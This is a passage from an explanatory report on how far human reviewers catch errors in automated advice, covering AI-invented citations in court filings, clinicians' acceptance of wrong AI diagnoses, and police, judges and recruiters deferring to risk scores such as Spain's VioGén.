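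*A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, observed in February 2026 that false quotations and misstatements of law are now a common form of the problem. Better tools may therefore reduce the number of errors while making those that remain harder to spot. It is still reasonable to blame carelessness, and unreasonable to blame only chatbots, because reading the cited decisions would have exposed the errors in Farris as surely as those in Mata.

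### What the count shows

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist at the business school HEC Paris, had identified 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. His database listed 979 in late January and 1,455 on May 17. Vaquill's breakdown dates from October, when the database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States. US entries involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and had reached 361 for 2026.

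The total may have stopped accelerating. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the slowdown mostly to better AI models and tools. But the counts for the latest quarters are probably incomplete. The database grew by 150 cases between October 10 and November 23, and only 117 cases had been recorded for the fourth quarter by then, so at least 33 of the additions must have been older cases that Charlotin found late.

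In most of the American entries (885 of 1,492), the person who used AI had no lawyer, so the first trained reader of the document was the opponent's lawyer or the judge. Among the 50 newest entries Charlotin had logged in late January 2026, 30 involved people representing themselves, 18 involved lawyers, one a prosecutor and one a judge. The database includes cases whether or not anyone was punished. Sixteen of the 50 ended with only a warning, and another 12 had no recorded outcome. Of the 587 American lawyer entries in Vaquill's count, 116 carried a professional sanction.

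The individual entries seem fairly reliable. Stanford CIS (2025), a research centre at Stanford Law School, read the orders behind 117 US entries on lawyers and other legal staff and discarded only three, two because they concerned people without a lawyer and one because it was a duplicate. In many entries, though, the court only implied that AI was the source of the false material.

Coverage outside the United States is thinner, because court records there are harder to obtain. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate tracker, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026 (Lee 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Bot Mutiny reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales for 2026 and found at least 25 cases with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. The two totals cover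 different periods and types of case.

Robert reports that Charlotin is not very worried about hallucinations because he considers the number of cases fairly low. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from a company that sells software to law firms, supports this by comparing the documented American cases with about 40 million US cases filed since January 2023, a rate of one in 41,000. But many of those 40 million cases may not have involved AI, and nobody knows how many did. Young lawyers certainly use it widely. In a 2026 survey cited by Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 96% of law firms' summer associates, who are mostly law students, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The database could therefore be growing partly because AI use is growing, even if each AI-assisted document were becoming more accurate.

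The larger gap is the citations that nobody caught. Most of the outcomes in the January list, such as warnings, struck filings and ignored arguments, suggest that a judge or an opponent noticed the false material in time. This is evidence that the later checks work at least some of the time. But the database can't be used to calculate an error adoption rate for courts, because it is a selected sample, as news reports are. It may miss an invented case that a lawyer withdraws before a judge comments. If an invented case persuades a judge, the database includes it only if somebody discovers it afterwards, as the justices did in Payne's appeal. An auditor could estimate the rate by drawing a random sample of past rulings and looking up every citation in them, which is far easier than establishing after the fact whether a diagnosis was right.

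## Do clinicians catch wrong AI suggestions?

Unlike a lawyer checking a citation, a doctor who doubts a suggested diagnosis can't look up the right answer. Checking the diagnosis means weighing the symptoms, tests and scans again, which is most of the work of making one. Researchers have therefore relied heavily on fictional patients and old scans, for which they know the answer and can plant wrong advice. Clinicians in these experiments often adopt the planted errors, but in daily work they also leave a lot of AI advice unused, including good advice.

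### Planted errors in diagnoses and messages

In a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients from short written descriptions, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources. Half the physicians got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six patients. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from then scored the reasoning, including the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for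 and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained planted errors. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians with error-free advice also put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the other group, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

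These averages cover all six vignettes, but only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three, the drop on the flawed vignettes was about 28 points, twice the 14-point average. The drop would be smaller if physicians who spotted an error then also distrusted sound advice. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger than the group average.

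Both groups in the trial had ChatGPT, and the control group's version had no planted errors, so the 14-point difference measures the effect of wrong advice relative to right advice. Physicians working without any AI might have scored above or below 73.3%. The trial also does not show that the training was useless. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison.

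Physicians seem to miss dangerous errors as well as minor ones. Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care physicians edit AI-drafted replies containing four errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Most of the physicians missed each error. Only five of the 20 noticed the one in the child's case, and one physician corrected all four.

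The reply about the child gave generic advice that may have been accurate for stomach viruses. A physician had to go back to the parent's message and think of a different diagnosis to see what was wrong, because proofreading the draft would not have revealed the error.

Telling clinicians about the system's mistakes may not be enough either. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, clinicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations even though they learned after every case whether the advice had been right.

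### Wrong and missing marks on scans

In an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), summarised by Sánchez, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

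A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested false alarms. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries, in 20 scans with and without AI. Both studies divided the readers by experience:

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly: wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated normal: no AI | Same scans rated normal: AI false alarm |
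|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI suggestion was wrong. The brain-scan result looks more encouraging for senior readers, although each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

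The mammogram figures are probably a poor guide to the size of the effect in a clinic, because 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than in clinical use. Like the trial by Qazi and colleagues, the mammogram study compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done without AI. The brain-scan study did compare readings with and without AI, and the false alarms clearly changed what inexperienced readers reported.

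Readers can also make errors of omission, missing a cancer because the software did not flag it. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 breast-screening examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and its designers deliberately included an unusually large number of software errors.

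### Specialists who keep their own answer

Dermatologists were much harder to mislead in an online experiment by Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), reported in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The 223 participants averaged 15 years' experience, and the researchers reached most of them through the German dermatologists' association. They judged whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer. They knew the system was about 80% accurate but not which five of its answers were wrong.

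| First answer | AI advice | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 |
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 |

The dermatologists kept their answer 86% of the time when they were right and the system was wrong (the RSR), but corrected themselves only 10% of the time when they were wrong and the system was right (the RAIR). In the Swedish eardrum study, the RSR was 46% and the RAIR was 51%. The dermatologists' accuracy rose by one percentage point, to 65%, but it would have been 79% if they had accepted every suggestion unread.

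After receiving wrong advice, the dermatologists gave a wrong final answer in 625 of 1,115 cases (56%), but they had already been wrong in 546 of the 1,115 before they saw the advice. The advice accounts for only about seven percentage points of the 56% error rate.

Küper and colleagues' scoring may exaggerate how much the dermatologists resisted the system's advice. Participants answered on a slider from 0 ("definitely benign") to 100 ("definitely malignant"), and any position between 41 and 60 counted as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from 20 to 55 after the system suggested malignancy had taken the advice seriously, but the change did not count as a correction.

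In an older online survey, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, family doctors reacted very differently to advice about skin lesions. Correct advice from a fictitious AI tool raised the accuracy of 50 general practitioners from 73.6% to 86.8%, but when the tool was wrong, only 10% of them disagreed with its diagnosis. Those who knew more about dermatology were better at rejecting wrong advice. The two experiments used different images and methods, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that resisting wrong advice depends on knowledge of the particular task and not just on being a doctor.

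Specialists sometimes abandon their own diagnosis for the AI's, and this can be the right choice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images. Their first diagnosis differed from the system's in 499 cases, and they switched to the system's answer in 395 of these, or 79%. The switch led to the right diagnosis in 379 cases. Across all the assessments, clinicians corrected 384 initial errors after AI support and changed 46 right diagnoses to wrong ones.

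Clinicians accepted 79% of the suggestions that contradicted their first diagnosis, including 16 wrong ones. They also rejected at least 33 wrong suggestions, since any suggestion a clinician rejected before reaching the right diagnosis must have been wrong. The error adoption rate in these disagreements was therefore at most 16 in 49, or about a third. Professors of otology accepted 66% of contradictory suggestions, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. But the professors' extra caution had a downside, because they reached the right diagnosis in only 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected the advice.

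### Alerts and drafts in daily work

Hospital software gave advice long before language models existed. Older prescribing programs warn about drug interactions, allergies and unusual doses, and clinicians dismiss a high share of these warnings. A dismissal can be correct, because the doctor may already know about the interaction and have decided that the patient needs both drugs, or the risk may be too small to matter.

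Clinicians are sometimes right to dismiss most of a system's alerts. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers evaluated it across 38,455 hospital stays, about 12% of its alerts were correct and it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. An individual doctor could not easily have worked out these rates, because clinicians see alerts one patient at a time.

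Clinicians also leave most AI-drafted messages unused. Staff at one New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts, but *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* found that the drafts still cut the time taken to answer a message by 6.8%. Low use also limits the harm from faulty drafts. If staff chose a fifth of drafts regardless of quality and then missed two-thirds of the errors, roughly the share that physicians missed in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, about 13% of faulty drafts would reach patients uncorrected. The real figure could be lower, because staff may reject some of the bad drafts before editing.

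*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, looked for copying of AI assessments in another live setting, where a chatbot gathered information from patients before they saw a specialist. If doctors had simply adopted the chatbot's assessments, their notes should have differed from those of colleagues who worked without it, but a statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets. Diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence of careful review, because doctors who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result, and a comparison of this kind would hardly detect a few adopted errors.

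### Does AI advice improve care?

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, has tested whether clinicians accept AI advice and whether patients benefit. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor to consult. In early 2024 Penda gave them AI Consult, a tool that used a language model to comment on a visit when the clinician clicked a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often disregarded advice that was correct and practical.

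Penda then redesigned the tool to check the notes automatically at several points in each visit. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one offers advice that the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert pops up, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing. The developers had to keep red alerts rare enough for clinicians to take them seriously. In early tests, the tool raised too many red alerts about missing details of a patient's history, and acknowledging one alert could trigger another, so the developers relaxed the threshold and fixed the loop.

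In a comparison of 39,849 visits, clinicians with the redesigned tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to independent physicians who reviewed the notes. The share of visits that triggered a red alert on the first check fell from 45% to 35% over the study. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians improving their own practice, though some may only have learned what to type to avoid an alert. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, whose model the tool used. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

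Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, most of them from outside Penda, followed this with a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025. Experts again rated the AI group's recorded diagnoses and treatment plans higher. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may therefore have helped a little, but the trial could not establish that it did. Failures were also so rare in both groups that better decisions could have lowered the rate only slightly.

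In the Penda trial, clinicians left good advice unused much more often than they adopted bad advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and in 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. At least 150 of the 232 rejections were of good advice, because only 82 of the 1,000 alerts fell short of the top two ratings. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases.

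Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest, a sign of a possible heart defect. She credits the tool's alert with prompting her to refer the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis. She says that on any other day "that child would have just gone home".

Breast screening provides better evidence of benefit. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. Sánchez reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI. A higher detection rate might mean only that screening found more harmless cancers, so the researchers also counted cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women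 with AI and 1.76 without it, which showed that AI support was not worse by this measure but did not show that it was better. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI tested more than advice, however, because the software also determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, it sent those with a high risk score to two radiologists and the rest to one. AI-STREAM, a non-randomised Korean study, comes closer to testing advice alone, because a single radiologist read each scan with or without AI support. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that cancer detection was 13.8% higher with AI (5.70 against 5.01 per 1,000), with no significant change in how many women the clinics called back.

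These gains are compatible with the eye-tracking study, in which radiologists missed more of the cancers that the software had left unmarked. AI support can cause such misses and still raise the total number of cancers found if it points out more cancers that radiologists would otherwise have overlooked. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, software that marks suspicious spots during the examination also raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth, from 40.4% to 54.8%. However, routine use of such software may erode doctors' skill at finding growths without it.

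Human review can also make a good system less accurate. Goh and colleagues gave 50 American physicians difficult written cases to diagnose, and those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In an essay in the medical journal JAMA, described in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argue from results like these that once AI alone reliably outperforms physicians at a task, adding a physician to correct its errors is likely to make care worse. They cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people tended to improve the results when they were better than the AI at the task and to worsen them when the AI was better.

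The dermatologists who would have done better by accepting everything fit this pattern. But most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, as Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge, and two of the four authors have business interests in medical AI. In a written case, somebody has already decided which symptoms matter and recorded them correctly, whereas a clinician at Penda has to do that before the software can give advice. Following every red alert there would have put a lot more good advice into practice, but patients would also have received 42 pieces of bad advice for every 1,000 alerts.

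### Task, format and reader

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of human-AI teams in medicine and found positive results in 76 of the 87 that compared clinicians with and without AI. Most of the studies measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. Clinicians can also perform better on average with AI while still accepting a large share of its wrong suggestions.

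How easily clinicians can check AI advice probably affects whether they catch its errors. Sánchez suggests that AI has done better in screening and colonoscopy than in open-ended diagnosis because a mark on an image directs the doctor to a particular spot that can be inspected quickly. Checking a suggested diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. This would explain why the physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues did so badly with wrong advice, and why those in the trial by Goh and colleagues gained so little from a model that outperformed them. No trial has tested this explanation directly, and it doesn't fully account for the brain-scan study, in which false alarms also pointed to particular spots but inexperienced readers often could not tell that the spots were harmless. Findings the AI misses are even harder to catch because no mark shows the reader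 where to look.

Clinicians in a Columbia University study were also more likely to defer to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports. The effect was particularly strong when the model's explanation came first. But answering independently first doesn't guarantee that people will resist wrong advice. Both the German dermatologists and the Swedish participants in the eardrum study answered alone before seeing any advice, and the Swedes abandoned right answers far more often than the Germans did.

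In the review by Strong and colleagues, 53 studies dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported that they made the output easier to interpret and improved accuracy. But 22 found that the format mattered, with some styles adding to clinicians' mental effort or making the system seem more certain than it was.

Doctors may accept wrong advice from an AI system much as they would from a colleague. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. It reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels.

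Knowledge of the task seems to be the best protection against wrong suggestions. Very experienced radiologists resisted them better than beginners, and general practitioners who knew dermatology resisted them better than those who didn't. But experts' confidence also leads them to reject good advice. Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists with more experience relied less on the system whether it was right or wrong. This is a problem for hospitals that buy AI to make up for a shortage of specialists, because the staff who gain most from right advice are often the least able to recognise wrong advice.

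## Do judges, police officers and recruiters depart from risk scores?

A risk score is a forecast, unlike a diagnosis, which is right or wrong on the day a doctor makes it. It estimates, for example, how likely a man is to attack his former partner again, or how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. Acting on the forecast can change what happens, since police protection may prevent the attack and a detained defendant cannot miss the hearing. So even afterwards it can be hard to tell whether a score was wrong, or whether a reviewer should have overruled it.

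People respond to risk scores in at least three ways. Spanish police accept nearly all of them. Judges in Kentucky changed their decisions when a law told them to consider a score, then drifted back towards their old habits. Child-welfare screeners in Pennsylvania overrode scores selectively, doing so more often when the score was faulty. But a second study of the Kentucky judges found that selective overriding can be biased.

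### How VioGén scores a case

VioGén is the Spanish interior ministry's system for cases of violence against women by a partner or former partner. It began operating in July 2007 (Elia, 2026, *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*). An officer interviews the woman, looks for witnesses and documents, and marks each risk indicator on a form as present, absent or unknown. The version in use in early 2022 had 35 questions, including whether the man had used a weapon, whether his threats or attacks had escalated in the past six months, and whether the woman had told him she wanted to leave. Some indicators, such as signs of jealousy or suicidal tendencies, count for more than others, according to a New York Times investigation carried by The Star.

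The current version, VioGén-2, follows the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), a police protocol in force since 30 June 2025. The software combines the answers and automatically assigns a low, medium, high or extreme risk of a new attack. The protocol abolished a fifth level, usually translated as "negligible", partly because some women rated at that level later suffered serious attacks. It also states that the system does not use machine learning and that its cut-offs do not change with use. VioGén is therefore a fixed statistical formula rather than what is now usually called AI, but an officer who receives its score has the same choice as a doctor who receives a suggested diagnosis.

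Officers may raise the risk level if they have evidence that the form's indicators do not cover, but they may not lower it. This guards against overconfident officers playing down a danger, but it also stops officers from correcting a score that is too high. The protocol calls the forms "semi-actuarial", meaning that a professional can adjust the formula's result. The Spanish Ministry of the Interior's public website, *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence*, describes VioGén as "an actuarial risk assessment model", a term that the protocol reserves for tools whose result professionals cannot change.

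Each level brings mandatory police measures in addition to those of the levels below it. The table combines the main measures in the protocol with Elia's figures for 31 October 2026:

| Level | Active cases | Main measures for the woman | Main measures for the man | Longest gap between later reassessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 89,541 | A 24-hour police number, safety advice, contact by phone or in person | Police ask him to hand over any licensed weapons | 60 days with court measures in force, 90 without |
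| Medium | 16,405 | Occasional checks at her home, workplace and children's schools | Regular checks that he is obeying court orders | 30 days |
| High | 1,026 | Talks about moving her elsewhere if police have not found him | Frequent random surveillance; police ask prosecutors for an electronic tracking device | 7 days |
| Extreme | 20 | Permanent protection by officers in person | Intensive monitoring of his movements | 72 hours |

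The step from low to medium risk matters most in practice, because almost 84% of the 106,992 active cases are rated low. A woman rated low risk gets phone numbers and follow-up contact. If she is rated medium risk, officers also check on her home.

The score also affects what the courts see. Police include the system's report in the file they send to the judge and prosecutor. If certain indicators occur together, the software adds a warning that the case may turn lethal and recommends a further expert assessment. According to the Ministerio del Interior's *Datos estadísticos* (2026), the monthly statistics for May, the software does this only in cases at medium risk or above. A case that stays at low risk therefore reaches the judge without the warning.

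### Acceptance by the police

Lobna Hemid reported her husband to the police near Madrid in January 2022, after he beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her as low risk, the police accepted the result, and her husband killed her seven weeks later.

Officials told the New York Times that police accept the scores about 95% of the time, although the force trains officers to overrule them when the evidence calls for it. The figure predates the current protocol, and it could reflect careful agreement or no review at all. The monthly statistics can't distinguish between the two, because they give the level of each case but not how many levels officers had raised. In the May 2026 statistics, 88% of the National Police's active cases were at low risk, compared with 78% of those handled by the Civil Guard, which polices mainly rural areas. The two forces may see different cases,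 or their officers may fill in the form differently or raise levels at different rates.

Officers also have practical reasons to leave a low score unchanged. Raising it commits the force to patrols and visits, and a police union told the New York Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. If a level requires more than an officer can provide, the protocol requires the officer to notify whoever controls the resources and record this in the system, but an officer who accepts a low score doesn't have to do either.

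### Killings after low scores

The New York Times also examined reports by a Spanish judicial agency, published between 2010 and 2022, which gave the risk scores of 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them. VioGén had placed 55 of the 98 at negligible or low risk. This figure and the 95% acceptance rate do not establish that officers accepted scores which a proper review would have corrected, though together they seem to suggest it.

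Most women in the system are rated at the lowest risk levels, so most victims could come from those levels even if the scores were fairly informative. When the investigation appeared, about 83% of active cases were at negligible or low risk. If the scores were unrelated to killings, about 81 of the 98 victims should have come from those levels, but only 55 did. This suggests that women rated at medium risk or above were almost four times as likely to be killed as women rated lower. The estimate is rough because the 83% describes the caseload in a single year, while the killings happened over a much longer period.

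According to the ministry, about 14% of women rated low risk and 8% of those rated negligible risk reported being harmed again. A low score can therefore be sound even if an attack follows. Showing that the score was wrong requires evidence that the facts available at the time called for a higher one. The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others.

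Those facts may never have reached the form. In Hemid's case, neighbours and staff at her children's school told the New York Times that the police had not interviewed them, and a police report noted that she was tired and wanted to go home. Even a careful review of the completed form would not have told an officer what they knew. Another woman, Luz, repeatedly received low scores because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell the police everything. After she began working with a specialist lawyer, better questioning raised her score to extreme, which a review of the score alone could hardly have done.

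Even a higher risk level might not have saved some of the victims. Hemid obtained a restraining order, but her husband largely ignored it and moved into a flat less than 500 metres away. Elia reports that by late November 2026, partners or former partners had killed 47 women in Spain that year. Thirteen of the women had previously reported their killer, and eight had restraining orders in force when they died. But a restraining order isn't the same as police surveillance, and regular patrols might have protected Hemid.

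The killings are also very rare compared with the number of low scores, which makes them hard to predict. The ministry counts 247 women killed after an assessment since 2007, about 0.03% of 814,000 reported victims. If officers today raised one in ten low-risk cases to medium, the medium group would grow by more than half. Unless officers could tell which women were in more danger than the score suggested, the raised cases would include only about one in ten of the low-risk women who would later be killed.

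Individual cases can give stronger evidence that review failed. In 2016, Stefany González Escarraman told police near Seville that her husband had punched and choked her, and that an object he threw had hit their three-year-old child. After an interview of about five hours, VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day, she went to court with a swollen black eye to ask for a restraining order. The judge refused, citing the VioGén score and the husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later, her husband killed her. In 2020, her family won a judgment against the state for failing to assess the risk adequately and protect her.

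In this case the relevant facts were available on the day, and both the police and the court could have acted on them. The judge was supposed to check the police assessment independently but relied on the same score. After Hemid got her restraining order, her brother-in-law says, he asked her public lawyer for help with her husband's threats, and the lawyer replied that the police would do nothing because the case had a low score. VioGén has no power to refuse a restraining order or decide that a threat will be ignored, but its de facto autonomy grows each time another official treats its score as settled.

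The ministry defends the system by saying that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. Spain made many other changes to its response to domestic violence over those years, and the figures include no comparison group, so they don't show whether VioGén caused the fall. The ministry had refused to open the algorithm to an outside audit by the time the New York Times published its investigation. Without officers' own estimates of risk from before they saw the score, nobody can calculate how often VioGén improves on their judgement or how often they abandon a correct judgement because of the score.

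### Hiring managers and low scores

Recruiters can accept scores wholesale without noticing, because a score often determines which applications they read. The ICO looked at employers who used automated tools to score applicants' "fit" for a job. Most believed the tools only supported decisions, since a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went through. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates.

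The ICO's case study describes a tool that rates each applicant red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red applicants' rejections as solely automated decisions, a legal category with its own safeguards, because the manager merely rubber-stamps them.

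A check of this kind can only catch cases where the tool overrates somebody, which the manager may notice when reading the application or at interview. If the tool underrates somebody, the application goes unread and the employer probably never learns what it missed. The tool will therefore look better to the manager than it is. Some employers don't make even this check. In a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by the background-checking company Zinc, which the ICO cites, 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

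Having people read every application would not necessarily remove a tool's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations, with recommendations from simulated AI systems. The researchers matched the CVs for quality and signalled each candidate's race through names and group memberships. Participants who had no AI advice, or advice without a racial preference, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases.

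The 90% figure is the upper end of the results, not a typical rate, and the participants were not managers filling a real vacancy. Because the candidates were equally qualified, each decision to follow the recommendation was defensible on its own, and the discrimination appeared only across many decisions. This makes the error particularly hard for a human check to catch, since a manager who sees one shortlist can't know that the tool has preferred the same group on all the others. An auditor with the full record could easily find the pattern.

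### Bail judges in Kentucky and Wisconsin

American judges have followed risk scores much less often than the Spanish police. Before trial, a judge decides whether to release a defendant and on what conditions. Many courts give the judge a score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a hearing or commit a new offence. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider such a score. The law also made release without a financial condition the default for defendants at low or moderate risk, though judges could override it by giving a reason.

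*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) compares decisions before and after the law, using records of more than a million Kentucky criminal cases. At first, judges considerably changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Judges then gradually returned to their earlier habits. If they had followed the recommendations, 90% of defendants would have been released immediately without a financial condition, but only 29% were.

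Like the unused message drafts in hospitals, these departures are weak evidence of careful review. Judges gradually returned to their earlier practice, which suggests that many had stopped looking at the scores and were setting the usual bail for each charge. They may also have learned from experience that they disagreed with the law's default. The small rise in releases came with more missed court dates and more crime before trial, so some of the judges' caution may have been justified.

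The new score's effect on judges in the Texas county that Sloan and colleagues studied also faded. But before-and-after comparisons like these can pick up other changes that happen at the same time. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that avoided this problem. Chance determined whether the judge received a defendant's Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial score with a recommendation attached. In the 1,891 cases analysed, providing the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. The researchers found only suggestive evidence that it led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men whom it rated as risky.

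*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) later used the same trial to compare the judge's choices between cash bail and release without it. The judge departed from the tool's recommendation in about 25% of the cases where it was available, and made a different decision from the one the tool would have recommended in about 30% of the cases where it was withheld. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only about five percentage points, from a base of roughly 70%, so most of the agreement was not due to deference.

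Spain has no equivalent figure for VioGén. If officers working without the score would have chosen the same level in 90% of cases, a 95% acceptance rate would mean that the score changed few decisions, but if they would have done so in only 60%, it would mean that the score changed many.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not measurably improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions, but that replacing the judge with the tool would have made those decisions worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* was less favourable to human discretion, finding that only one judge in ten outperformed the algorithm when overruling it. The two studies covered different courts and tools and defined a good decision differently. Neither supports a general rule that judges should defer to a score or ignore it.

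### Selective overrides

The best case for human review comes from a software fault at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff decide which reports of suspected child abuse and neglect to investigate. Since 2016, a tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20 for each report, based on public records about the family. The highest scores lead to an investigation by default, and staff who disagree need a supervisor's approval. For a time, the software miscalculated some of the inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low.

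De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions. The screeners began taking the tool into account after it was introduced, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong than when it was right, even where an override required a supervisor's approval.

The fault let the researchers study errors that arose by accident during real work with real families, which experiments with planted errors usually cannot do. The screeners also had information that did not depend on the score, because they had spoken to the caller or read the allegation and could look up the family's history themselves. Spanish police officers also have independent information, at least in principle, but a hiring manager who never opens a low-scoring application does not.

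The Allegheny result has limits. A "wrong" score means one that differed from what the tool would have produced without the fault, but the correct score could itself have been a poor guide to whether a child was in danger. Screeners also followed some of the faulty scores, so their review reduced the harm from the fault without removing it. Finally, a fault that produces a score badly out of line with the allegation is probably easier to notice than a small but systematic bias in a tool that is working as designed.

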